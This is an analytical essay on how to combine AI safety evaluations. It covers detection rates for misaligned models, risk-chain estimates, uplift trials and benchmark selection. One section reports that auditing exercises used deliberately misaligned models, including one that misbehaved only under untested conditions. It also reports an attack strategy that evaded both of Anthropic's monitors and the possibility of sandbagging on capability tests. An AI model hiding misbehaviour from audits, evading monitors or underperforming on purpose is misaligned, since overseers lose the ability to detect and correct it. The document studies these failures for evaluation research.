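| Clean results | Independent misses | A third of dangerous models are hard to catch | A ninth are impossible to catch |
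|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 0.26% | 0.77% | 0.77% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 0.52% | 0.80% |
| 10 | below 0.001% | 0.03% | 1.65% |

In the last column, the third clean result slightly raises the chance of danger because, by then, nearly all the remaining dangerous models always pass, while safe models fail each test 10% of the time. If those dangerous models also set off false alarms 10% of the time, further clean results would leave the chance unchanged.

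The last two columns have the same correlation between any two tests, yet after ten clean results their values differ by a factor of more than 50. So a developer can't tell from pairwise correlations how much ten clean results are worth. It also needs to know whether some dangerous models go undetected by all of its tests, and the most direct way to find out is to build dangerous models and run the tests on them.

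### Detecting a misaligned model

An alignment assessment is a set of tests and investigations meant to reveal whether a model has harmful goals or tendencies. In July 2026, Alexa Pan analysed how likely such assessments are to detect a misaligned model, and examined Anthropic's April report on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic concludes in the report that the overall risk from the model acting against its developers' intentions is "very low, but higher than for previous models". The report also contains some of the best public evidence on detection rates.

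Anthropic has run four exercises in which it deliberately trained misaligned models and checked whether its auditing methods would find them. The audits succeeded in the first three and failed in the most recent. If each exercise counts as one trial, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 19% to over 99%. Starting from a 5% chance of danger, and again assuming that 10% of safe models fail, a clean audit would lower that chance to 4.5% at the bottom of the interval and to under 0.1% at the top.

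That calculation wrongly treats the trained models as a random sample of misaligned models. For the latest exercise, Anthropic chose a behaviour that would be hard for an audit to find. In separate work, an automated auditor without human help found 7 of 10 unusual behaviours that researchers had planted through a model's instructions. Neither figure measures how often audits detect misalignment that arises by accident, which may be easier or harder to find.

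There is less evidence on false alarms. In one exercise, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three malign models and flagged neither of the two benign ones. In another, a brief manual review found highly concerning behaviour in all four misaligned models, but also some concerning behaviour in the four ordinary models used for comparison. Anthropic attributes the behaviour in the ordinary models to how it had trained them.

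The failed exercise helps show which methods miss the same problems. The model misbehaved only under conditions that the audit didn't create. Anthropic's staff don't currently create those conditions in everyday work either, so a trial period of internal use would also have missed the problem. But Anthropic's monitoring system detected the harmful behaviour, and its checks on training data detected the data used to produce it. For this model, a clean audit and an uneventful trial together would have been little more evidence of safety than one of them alone, while the checks on training data would have added a lot. Monitoring helps too, although it can detect a harmful act only once the model has attempted it.

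The monitoring's detection rates vary just as much from case to case. The newer of two monitors caught 93% of 69 runs in which the model had completed a hidden task, up from 70% for the older one. It also flagged about 1% of ordinary internal activity, up from 0.3%, as usually happens when a monitor misses less. On most of the other test sets it caught over 80%. But when a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for weaknesses in the system, both monitors caught roughly none of the attacks that used the best strategy found, which an average over the test sets would not have predicted.

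Anthropic bases its conclusion on more than the audit. It separately assesses whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed, using evidence it calls "often independent". It acknowledges that an audit may miss behaviour that occurs only in rare circumstances, but considers such behaviour less dangerous than a consistent hidden goal, which an audit has more chances to detect.

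Still, both parts of the assessment rely on the judgement that Mythos Preview is poor at keeping secrets and carrying out covert tasks. Anthropic cites this as a reason for its moderate confidence that its audit would detect a consistently misaligned model and that its monitoring would detect most of the harmful actions the assessment considers. The judgement comes largely from capability tests. Anthropic thinks the model is unlikely to have deliberately underperformed on them, but can't rule it out. If the judgement is wrong, the audit and the monitoring are both less reliable, much as a single misunderstanding could cause errors in both the specification and the oracle.

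A later Anthropic risk report has a similar structure. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and bases this on four converging sub-claims. One assumes that earlier, less capable models behave similarly because Anthropic trained them in similar ways. Similar training could also carry an undetected flaw from one model to the next.

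Developers could measure some of this dependence by running every detection method on every deliberately misaligned model, along with ordinary models for comparison, and publishing which models each method caught. Littlewood and colleagues needed only a similar table of each method's miss rate for each fault to estimate how much a second method would improve detection.

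## Combining tests of different steps towards harm

Alarm rules treat each test as another chance to catch the same danger. But many evaluations measure different conditions that must all be met before anyone is harmed: the model can do something dangerous, the model or a user attempts it, the safeguards fail, and damage follows. For example, a hacking benchmark measures ability, while red-teaming measures whether safeguards hold.

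An additive composite makes little sense for such tests. If nobody ever attempts an attack, the risk is zero however capable the model is, so a developer has to multiply the estimates instead. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk as how often a chain of events starts, times the probability that it runs to the end, times the harm that results. They also cite a simpler formula by Wisakanto and colleagues:

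P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse).

The vertical bar means "given that", so each probability assumes the earlier conditions hold. A safeguards test for this calculation should therefore measure how often safeguards fail against people seriously trying to misuse the model, rather than against typical users.

### Finding the uncertain step

Suppose a developer expects ten serious attempts a year to use its model for a certain kind of cyberattack. It estimates that safeguards fail in 5% of attempts and that, when they fail, the model's help is good enough for the attack to succeed 20% of the time. That gives 10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one every ten years.

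Each of these numbers could be wrong by a large factor, so it is easier to measure the uncertainty on a log10 scale, where 1 means a factor of ten. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.3 for capability (a factor of about 2), 0.8 for attempts (about 6) and 0.5 for safeguards (about 3). Multiplying the estimates adds their logarithms, and if the errors are independent, their variances add too. The total uncertainty is

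√(0.3² + 0.8² + 0.5²) = 0.99.

The 95% range runs from about one attack in 900 years to nine a year. Halving the uncertainty about capability with better tests would reduce the total uncertainty only to 0.96, and even a perfect capability test would reduce it only to 0.94, because most of the uncertainty comes from other factors. Halving the uncertainty about attempts would reduce the total to 0.71. Murray and colleagues recommend using risk models in this way to find where more evaluation would help most.

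The uncertainty also raises the expected harm. If the three estimates are medians and their errors are normally distributed on the log scale, the median of their product is 0.1 attacks a year, but the mean is about 13 times higher. The number of attacks can't fall below zero but could be much higher than 0.1, and those high values raise the mean. A release committee that just multiplies its median estimates will therefore underestimate the expected harm.

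### When the steps are related

Multiplying the average success rates for each step can underestimate risk when the same attackers are more likely to succeed at several steps. Suppose 10% of attackers are skilled enough to turn the model's help into a real attack. Safeguards fail against 32% of these attackers and 2% of the others, so they fail against 5% of attackers overall. Multiplying the averages gives 10% × 5% = 0.5%, but the true success rate is 10% × 32% = 3.2%, more than six times as high.

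The developer's errors may also be correlated. If a model is more capable than the developer estimated from its tests, more people may try to misuse it, and it may be better at helping them get past the safeguards. The table shows the total uncertainty in the example both when the errors are independent and when every pair has a correlation of 0.5.

| Uncertainty halved | Total if independent | Total if correlated at 0.5 |
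|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.33 |
| Capability | 0.96 | 1.05 |
| Attempts | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Safeguards | 0.89 | 0.97 |

When errors are correlated, the total is larger, but a capability test helps much more because its result is also evidence about attempts and safeguards. The developer gets this benefit only if it revises its estimates of those too.

### From refusal rates to expected losses

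Most safety benchmarks don't estimate risk. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. The review recommends estimating risk as severity times likelihood, as safety engineers do.

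The likelihood of harm depends partly on how often people make each kind of request. For each kind of harmful request, Yu and colleagues multiplied the share that a model answered in the AIR 2024 benchmark by the frequency of such requests in WildChat, the public collection of conversations. The table gives their results for Claude 3 Haiku, an older model.

| Category | Refusal rate | Requests per 100,000 | Estimated harmful answers per 100,000 |
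|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 50 | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 140 | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 790 | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5,930 | 1,150 |

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content are close, but the estimated number of harmful answers is almost ten times higher for sexual content. Weighting by how common each kind of request is can change how models rank overall, though not within a category. On a plain average of the four categories, Claude 3 Opus refused slightly more than the small model Llama 3 8B (85% against 83%). With the weighting, Opus gives about 2,000 harmful answers per 100,000 requests and Llama about 1,370. Sexual content makes up most of both totals, but each answer about extremism may do more damage, so the comparison still needs to account for severity.

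In an appendix, Yu and colleagues use a longer chain of steps to estimate how much a medium-sized platform might lose each year if users got GPT-4 Turbo to infringe copyright.

| Factor | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Queries a year | 3.65 million | 1,000 daily users with 10 queries each |
| Queries that try a copyright jailbreak | 1% | Share of WildChat queries that use any known jailbreak |
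| Attempts that succeed | 0.6% | HarmBench |
| Infringements that lead to a lawsuit | 0.2% | US copyright cases divided by takedown notices |
| Typical award | $31,591 | 202 US awards, 2011–2020 |

The product is about $14,000 a year, which Yu and colleagues round to $10,000, the nearest power of ten. They present the figure as an illustration because they had no estimate of how many jailbreaks concern copyright and used the share of all jailbreaks instead. If only one jailbreak in 50 concerned copyright, the loss would be about $280. A second copyright benchmark could hardly change the estimate that much.

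The typical award is also a poor basis for an expected loss because it is an average on the log scale, which a few huge awards barely affect. If the awards are normally distributed on that scale, with the spread that Yu and colleagues report, the ordinary average and the expected loss are both about 13 times higher.

How widely people use a model can matter more than its test results. Yu and colleagues tested models on made-up scenarios about the mental health of American teenagers. In the scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 gave inadequate answers equally often (12.5%), but the estimated potential harm was about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol. This was mainly because the researchers assumed ChatGPT had 59% of the use and Claude 3%.

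Dobbe objects that this kind of risk model suits components that fail at random better than AI systems, whose failures arise from interactions with people and institutions. Yu and colleagues reply that nuclear power and aviation have the same problem, and that engineers in those fields use the estimates to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest sources of risk, then add safety margins. This reply is a good defence of using the chain to decide what to test next, but a weaker defence of the final dollar figure.

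### Asking experts what a score means

No one has data for many of the numbers in such chains, so researchers ask experts to estimate them. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) studied one step of an attack on a large company, in which criminals who have already got in by email try to create and install working malware. Professional forecasters had put their chance of success at 25% without AI. The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve them. For each task, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success with an AI model that could solve that task but nothing harder. They then discussed their estimates in two groups and revised them.

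The experts thought 2024 models would raise the chance to between 30% and 35%, and a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%. Only seven experts finished, and the researchers excluded two who had misread the question. The second range was wide in large part because the two groups disagreed. One thought a model able to solve hard exercises would greatly help criminals with limited skills, while the other thought isolated puzzles had little to do with the messier work of building real malware.

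The groups disagreed about what a score means, not about what any model had scored. Murray and colleagues point out that more exercises of the same kind would not settle this disagreement, and they recommend tests that are closer to real attacks. The risk this step can add is also limited, because a 25% chance can rise at most fourfold, while the number of attackers could grow much more.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) extended the approach to nine complete attack scenarios. The risk in each scenario is the product of the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. Nine human experts made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller firms, and language models simulating experts did so for the other eight.

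In the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the language models' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Errors like these multiply, so if the estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were each 70% too low, the estimated risk would be 37 times too low.

With the AI models available in October 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. The fall in the other two was probably partly an artefact. The language models' estimates often had narrower ranges than the estimates without AI, which cut off the high values that raise an average.

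All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the results. If their errors are independent, halving the uncertainty about any one of them would reduce the total by only 10%. The simulation allows for some dependence because it takes all four factors from one expert at a time, and an expert who is pessimistic about one factor can be pessimistic about the rest. But it assumes that each stage of an attack either succeeds or fails, so it misses cases where attackers get through an early stage clumsily and leave traces that make a later stage harder.

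These numbers are opinions. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no data connect a benchmark score to the number of attackers or the damage they do. Their results also give some reason to doubt the estimates. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had ignored that figure. Only some of the experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wide ranges, as all of them should have.

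Murray and colleagues reply that direct experiments are expensive, sometimes impossible (no one can run a realistic trial with elite state hackers), and unable to measure models that don't exist yet. The nuclear industry also relies on expert estimates, and precise numbers let experts see where they disagree. These are good reasons to ask experts, but they don't make the answers accurate, and the researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The estimates can at least be proved wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and real losses don't change, its makers will know they have to revise it.

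### Good evidence that doesn't connect

Multiplying estimates from different studies also assumes that their results can be combined this way. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that two sound studies can fail to support the conclusion people draw from combining them. In one example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it gets the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in memos drafted by a legal research tool. These results don't show that the reviewed memos are correct. If the tool misses an important case in 20% of requests and the lawyers don't look for missing cases, a fifth of the memos will still be defective.

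Reynolds recommends checking whether the two studies cover the same system, kind of case, conditions, outcome and period. If the studies differ on any of these, the evaluator needs separate evidence to connect them.

Even a complete match may not be enough. Let *B* be a system's benchmark score, *D* whether a draft is defective and *Z* whether the memo is still defective after review. Then

P(*Z* | *B*) = Σ P(*Z* | *D*, *B*) × P(*D* | *B*),

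where the sum covers defective and sound drafts. A study of review usually measures P(*Z* | *D*), averaged over all systems. An evaluator can safely use that average only if review works equally well on drafts from high-scoring and low-scoring systems.

Suppose a system with a high benchmark score produces 10 defective draft memos in 100 and one with a low score produces 40. The low-scoring system's defects are obvious fake citations, and reviewers catch all of them. The high-scoring system's defects are missing cases, and reviewers catch only 5 of the 10. Reviewers miss 10% of the defects overall, and multiplying each system's defect rate by that figure predicts that 1 defective memo in 100 remains for the high-scoring system and 4 for the other. The true figures are 5 and 0, so the system that scored higher on the benchmark leaves more defects after review. The same could happen with AI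 safeguards if more capable models write harmful answers that filters find harder to recognise.

Reynolds also describes an imaginary law firm in Ontario that wants to use a research tool for two kinds of employment question. The developer's benchmark result is for the underlying model, but the firm needs to know how often memos written by the whole tool still have defects after its own lawyers check them. It tests 200 past requests of each kind and will accept defects in up to 3% of memos after review. Reynolds made up the results to show how the reasoning works.

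| Type of request | Defective drafts | Defective after review | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clauses | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | Supported |
| Termination clauses, with irrelevant cases added to the search results | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | Unresolved |
| Length of notice | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Rejected |

Review removes 97% of the defects in ordinary termination memos but only 65% of those in notice memos, so the firm can't assume the rate for one type applies to the other. The middle result is unresolved because the true defect rate could be slightly above 3%. The firm has also tested only one tool, so it can't tell whether benchmark scores predict defects. It doesn't need to know for this decision, because its own test has replaced the benchmark as evidence. Rates measured in production can likewise replace benchmarks for common kinds of AI misbehaviour, but for rare disasters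 a developer may have no better evidence than the chain.

Reynolds accepts that existing theories of test validity can already accommodate his checks. He doesn't show how large an error a poor connection causes. An evaluator could allow for this error by treating the connection as another uncertain factor. In the cyberattack example, adding a factor with an uncertainty of 0.5 raises the total uncertainty from 0.99 to 1.11.

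Some evidence suggests that the same safeguard can work differently on different models. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, audited 16 benchmarks and found that none scored whether an answer helps the user check it, although the user is often the last person who could stop an error. They then gave three models several sets of instructions, including one that told them to help users verify their answers, and collected 180 transcripts. On a scale from 0 to 2, this instruction raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for helping users check answers from 0.42 to 2.00, but GPT-4o scored 0.33 with or without it. A developer that measured the benefit on one of these models and assumed it would be the same on the other would have been badly wrong. Vishwarupe and colleagues did not test whether users caught more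 errors, so the instruction's effect on harm is unknown.

### Trials with people

Benchmarks leave evaluators to assume how far a model's ability helps a person. Human uplift trials measure this directly. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend comparing people who have ordinary tools such as web search, people who also have the AI model, and the model working alone. The model-alone condition shows whether the people contribute anything or just pass on its output. The main result is the uplift ratio:

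U = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it.

If performance is the share of people who succeed, the developer can easily use the ratio in a risk chain by multiplying the success rate without AI by U. The experts' estimates for malware, a rise from 25% to between 30% and 35%, give a ratio of 1.2 to 1.4. But a trial can't measure how many people would attempt an attack, because the researchers tell the participants to try. That number is the largest uncertainty in the cyberattack example.

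The ratio can also mislead when success is rare. If nobody succeeds without the model and someone succeeds with it, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model makes a new kind of harm possible, but in a small trial an infinite U could easily be due to luck. If all 30 people without the model fail, their true success rate could still be nearly 10%.

Vaccaro and colleagues criticise existing trials, including ones by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, for small samples, missing control groups and inconsistent methods. They want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, and give a fivefold uplift as an example. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 25% takes about 76 people in each group. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 715 per group, and a trial with only 76 per group would miss it almost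 four times out of five. Doubling the number of successful attacks could matter a great deal if the damage is severe, so the developer should consider the other steps towards harm when choosing the sample size.

Researchers also can't ask people to build a real weapon, so participants do a safer task that needs similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using the safe task to draw conclusions about a dangerous one only if performance on it predicts performance on similar tasks with an R² above 0.25. That threshold is equivalent to a validity of only 0.5, and it is tested on other safe tasks, so the connection to the dangerous task remains partly an assumption.

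Trials can take months, while new models appear much faster. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest using the results of past trials to fit a regression that predicts a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. Developers would run a new trial only as a spot check or when the prediction is worrying. They could also use the trial results to check whether adding another benchmark improves the forecast, without waiting for real attacks. But trials would cover few models, so for a long time the regression could support only one or two benchmarks as predictors.

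## Choosing which evaluations to combine

A developer with outcomes for just a few models can reliably fit weights for only one or two tests, but it may have dozens to choose from. It can shorten the list by dropping tests whose results it can infer from the others. This requires only test scores, so researchers have been able to try it on a large scale.

### Inferring scores from other scores

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks, so just 23.3% of the resulting table is filled. Their method, BenchPress, predicts the missing scores by matrix completion, which finds a simple pattern in the known cells and uses it to fill the gaps.

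BenchPress converts each percentage score *s* to log(*s*/(100 − *s*)). This spreads out scores near 0 and 100, where models bunch together, so the step from 90% to 99% counts for over six times as much as the step from 50% to 59%. It then standardises each benchmark and roughly estimates each missing score. For example, if a model usually scores 0.8 standard deviations above average, its missing score is probably about 0.8 standard deviations above average too.

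BenchPress corrects this guess using two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark. If the model's numbers are 0.5 and −0.4 and the benchmark's are 0.6 and 0.5, the correction is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, which raises the prediction to 0.9 standard deviations above average. The program starts with random values for these numbers. It fits the models' numbers to the known scores while holding the benchmarks' fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. A small ridge penalty limits how much the numbers fit noise. The program then converts its predictions back to percentages.

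Two factors seem to be enough. Predictions of deliberately hidden scores were most accurate with two factors and less accurate with more. Two factors also explained over 90% of the variation in the parts of the table without gaps, but these parts are small. One had 42 models and four benchmarks, and another had six models and 13 benchmarks. The first factor is close to general capability. The second mostly separates coding and long-document benchmarks from web-search and competition-maths ones.

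Zeng and Papailiopoulos then looked for a few benchmarks whose scores would predict the scores on the rest. They added one benchmark at a time, always choosing the one that most reduced the prediction error. The first five were GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam (both hard academic questions), Codeforces (programming contests), MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). With these five scores, the median error was 3.93 percentage points. Five cheaper benchmarks did nearly as well, with a median error of 4.55 points.

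These figures make the predictions look somewhat more accurate than they are. The researchers chose the five benchmarks using the same scores they then predicted, and they counted the five known scores as predictions with no error. The average model has 31 scores, so if five are known, about a sixth of the errors are zero by definition. In a stricter test, they predicted the scores of 27 models using five randomly chosen scores per model and data only from models released earlier. The median error was 4.83 points, though this figure also counts the known scores as perfect predictions.

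Errors of this size don't matter for some purposes. When two models were at least five points apart on a benchmark, BenchPress ranked them correctly 92% of the time, compared with 84% for all pairs that weren't tied. Developers run the same benchmarks repeatedly during training to compare versions of a model. They could reasonably skip most of those runs and still run every test on the version they plan to release.

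### Why inferred scores are not enough

Zeng and Papailiopoulos stress that a benchmark can be worth running even when its score can be inferred, because the results can still show where a model fails, whether it may have seen the questions before, and how it performs on new kinds of data.

A more basic limit is that five benchmarks could perfectly recover the scores on all the others and still not predict harm, if none of the 133 benchmarks predicted it. Most of the known scores come from tests of maths, coding, tool use and knowledge, so the two-factor pattern is mainly a finding about capability. The table's "Safety" benchmark was one of the five most weakly related to the general-capability factor.

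The search also tends to leave out tests of unusual dangers. The program picks benchmarks that resemble many others early, because they help to predict all those scores. If a test of a rare danger is unlike any other test, it helps to predict only its own score, so the program would probably pick it late, even if no other test could detect that danger.

A developer could instead use the predictions to decide which tests it most needs to run. BenchPress was less accurate for benchmarks that had few known scores, a wide spread of scores or no close correlation with another benchmark. Removing all the other benchmarks in the same category made no detectable difference to its accuracy, which fits the earlier finding that a test's label is a poor guide to which other tests its results agree with. A score that BenchPress predicts badly may contain new information or just noise, so the developer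 should check the test's reliability before giving it priority.

### Adding tests by gain and cost

When outcomes are available, the developer can choose tests by how well they predict them. In stepwise selection, the developer starts with the test that best predicts outcomes for models left out of the fit. The developer then tries adding each remaining test, keeps the one with the largest gain in held-out prediction per unit of cost, and repeats this until the best remaining gain is within the error of its estimate.

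Suppose three new candidates, Tests A, B and C, have validities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.30. Test A alone has an R² of 0.25. The table shows what happens when the developer adds Test B or Test C. The costs are invented.

| Added to Test A | Overlap with A | R² of the pair | Gain in percentage points | Cost | Gain per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test B | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.2 | $500 | 0.45 |
| Test C | 0.20 | 0.29 | 4.2 | $10,000 | 0.42 |

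A developer that chose the two tests with the highest validity would pick A and B, but B adds almost nothing to A. Adding C to A helps far more, even though C has the lowest validity. If C's overlap with B is also 0.20, adding B to A and C would raise R² only from 29.2% to 29.3%.

Yet B has the higher gain per dollar because it is cheap. This is why the procedure needs a minimum gain as well as the ratio of gain to cost. The developer would need about 2,600 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting B's contribution, compared with about 140 for C's, so in practice it could never distinguish B's gain from zero.

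Even C isn't worth adding if the developer has to estimate its weight from very few models. If the scores are normally distributed, adding C improves predictions for new models, on average, only when the developer has more than 21 models to fit the weights. With fewer, the error from estimating an extra weight hurts predictions more than C's information helps. For B, the threshold is about 340 models. A developer with less data could still use C if it set the weights in advance.

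Adding one test at a time can also miss the best combination. Suppose Test 1 has a validity of 0.50, while Tests 2 and 3 each have a validity of 0.45. Tests 2 and 3 are unrelated to each other, but each has an overlap of 0.60 with Test 1. Stepwise selection starts with Test 1, and adding either of the others raises R² to 28.5%. Tests 2 and 3 together have an R² of 40.5%. Ten candidates form only 45 pairs, so the developer can easily calculate R² for every pair. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that more exhaustive searches did little or no better than their stepwise search, but they were recovering scores that mostly share one factor, and tests chosen to predict harm may behave differently.

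The more combinations a developer tries, the more likely it is that one will show a large gain by chance. The developer should therefore repeat the whole search each time it leaves out a model family, and then use the tests selected in that search to make predictions for that family. If the selected tests change a lot from one repetition to the next, the data are too weak to support a choice, and the developer should probably decide based on cost or coverage.

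Running a test can itself be risky. Evaluators run some tests with the usual safeguards switched off to see how the model behaves without them. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access after incidents of its own. A test that could cause an incident needs a much larger gain to justify it.

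Reading the logs of tests that have already run is sometimes the cheapest way to learn more. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that an agent's log contains information that a pass or fail leaves out, and that reading it costs far less than running more tests. In the logs of a test where agents handle airline customers' requests, they found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered the agents' measured success over five attempts by nearly 50%. Logs can also show that an agent looked up the answer, or that it did something dangerous on the way to a correct result. Logs can therefore correct a misleading score. These cases don't show whether logs improve forecasts of harm after release, but a developer could test that by adding a score from the logs to its baseline.

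### Coverage

For most serious harms, the developer has no observed outcomes to test predictions against, so it has to choose evaluations by properties that should make them useful. It can start by checking that the set covers the failures it worries about.

*BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for this. The user describes a use in plain words, and a language model writes three sample questions for it. The tool finds the most similar questions in more than 20 benchmark suites, and the same model removes those that are clearly irrelevant. In the researchers' automatic check, 89% of the results for broad topics and 84% of those for skills were at least partly relevant, compared with only 56% for specific applications, such as tips on winter gardening.

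A search for questions about programming in Go found far fewer than a search for questions about Python, so a high "programming" score may mostly reflect Python. An AI developer could search its safety tests in the same way, for example for tests of whether agents delete backups. If it finds none, it has a gap, however many other tests it runs. It would still have to check that a model that deletes backups would fail any tests it did find, since a test can cover the subject without detecting the fault.

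BenchBrowser can also reveal when tests of the same ability rank models differently. In one example, models that ranked highest on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism ranked nearly last when they had to choose how a passage about it continued. If both tests are meant to measure the same knowledge, at least one is probably measuring something about its format. A developer that saw only the low correlation between them could mistake them for complementary tests.

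A set of evaluations can be balanced in one respect and narrow in another. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that combines four public evaluations with the company's own test of whether refusals withstand common attacks. The index measures both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. The article also mentions recent incidents in which models caused harm while persistently pursuing a goal. An index of refusals doesn't cover such failures, since the user may have asked for something harmless. Artificial Analysis calls the index a first step.

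### A different method

A test that uses a different method from the existing ones is less likely to share their errors, but only if the difference affects how the test can go wrong. For example, ten sets of single-turn questions will all miss a failure that appears only late in a conversation, even if each set is worded differently.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) points out that when developers call a model safer than its predecessor, they mean that it scored better on a set of tests someone built. The company recommends, among other things, testing over several turns of conversation. Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a user who seems to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, but together they suggest that the user is planning a romance scam. Anthropic has a second model play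 the user and respond to what the tested model says, and one inappropriate reply from the tested model fails the whole conversation.

Business Standard and Ryan both argue for multi-turn tests on the grounds that attackers tend to escalate gradually. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026), at the technology company Cisco, found that single-turn and multi-turn attacks ranked 15 models differently. This shows that one kind of test can't replace the other, but it doesn't show which ranking is closer to what happens after release.

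Failing a whole conversation for one bad reply makes the grader's accuracy much more important. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of acceptable replies, a model that gives only acceptable replies will fail about 10% of ten-turn conversations. The failure rate also rises with the length of the conversation. A model with an independent 2% chance of giving an inappropriate reply on each turn fails 18% of ten-turn conversations and 33% of twenty-turn ones. A developer comparing models should therefore keep the number of turns the same and have people check a sample of the failures.

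### Reliability and room below the ceiling

A new method is of little use if its results are mostly noise. A multi-turn simulation can develop differently each time, so the developer may have to run it many times to get a stable score. This is a reason to include repeated runs in the cost of a test.

A test also can't distinguish models that all get nearly perfect scores. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem for 158 benchmarks using results from the technical reports of 117 models. The index combines three scores with roughly equal weights.

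The discrimination score depends on how many pairs of models have clearly different results and how widely the middle 80% of results are spread. The score for room below the ceiling measures how far models are from a perfect result, giving more weight to capable models. A fifth of this score comes from projecting the average result 30 days ahead. The third score, impact, measures how widely the benchmark is reported for capable models.

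Humanity's Last Exam ranked first, with a score of 0.68 out of 1. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, ranked 140th, with 0.22. AIME 2025, a maths contest, illustrates why popularity is a poor guide. It has reported results for 61 models, but it scored only 0.12 for how much models can still improve on it.

The Benchmark Health Index can help a developer remove tests that are no longer informative, but it doesn't use outcome data, so a benchmark that scores well on it may not predict harm at all. Its impact score seems particularly unsuitable for choosing safety tests because it penalizes unusual tests that few developers have adopted, which may be the most likely to add new information.

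The measure of discrimination can also mislead. It counts two models as different if their results differ by more than 2% of the benchmark's observed range, so when all the results are close together, even tiny differences count. HumanEval, a coding benchmark, has results from only four models, yet it gets the maximum for this part of the score because all six pairs pass the threshold. A safer rule would compare each difference with the variation between repeated runs.

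### Resistance to training

Developers can train a model towards a test, deliberately or by accident. The model may recognise questions that leaked into its training data. If the grader rewards something superficial, such as a warning at the start of an answer, the model may also learn to add the warning and still give the harmful information. Business Standard reports that Anthropic recommends new and varied questions for this reason.

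The developer can measure part of the problem by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the results. If one model's result drops by 20 points and another's doesn't change, the new version will probably be the better predictor. If the questions are private, other developers will take longer to train towards them, but a company that owns both the model and the questions could still do so. Using an outside evaluator that keeps its own questions private avoids this.

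### Whether a result would change the decision

The value of information is how much a developer can expect to reduce its losses by using a test result to make a better decision. A result that wouldn't change the decision has no value in this sense, even if it improves the forecast.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous. Holding back a safe model costs $1 million, and releasing a dangerous one costs $15 million. Without a test, the developer would release the model, because the expected loss from releasing it is $750,000, compared with $950,000 from holding it back. A test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones reduces the expected loss to $245,000. The developer should therefore be willing to pay up to $505,000 for it.

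If the model passes, the developer might consider a second, equally good test. At these costs, the developer should hold the model only if the chance of danger is above 6.25%. If the two tests miss dangerous models independently, failing the second test would raise the chance to 8.6%. The developer would then hold the model, so the second test would be worth about $40,000. If the misses correlate at 0.5, failing the second test would raise the chance only to 4.5%. The developer would release the model whatever the result, so the second test would be worth nothing.

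The order of the results matters too. If the model had failed the first test, the chance of danger would be 30%. With correlated misses, a pass on the second test would lower it to 4.5%, which would justify a release at these costs. The same test can therefore be worthless after one result and useful after another, so a developer may do better to choose its next test after seeing the last result than to fix the whole list in advance. (It should still write down the rule for choosing beforehand, or it could keep testing until it gets the answer it wants.)

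Before paying for a test, a release committee can do a simple version of this calculation by asking each member what they would do after a good result and after a bad one. If no member's decision would change with the result, the money would be better spent elsewhere, unless the result will help with safeguards or future models.

### Where the criteria conflict

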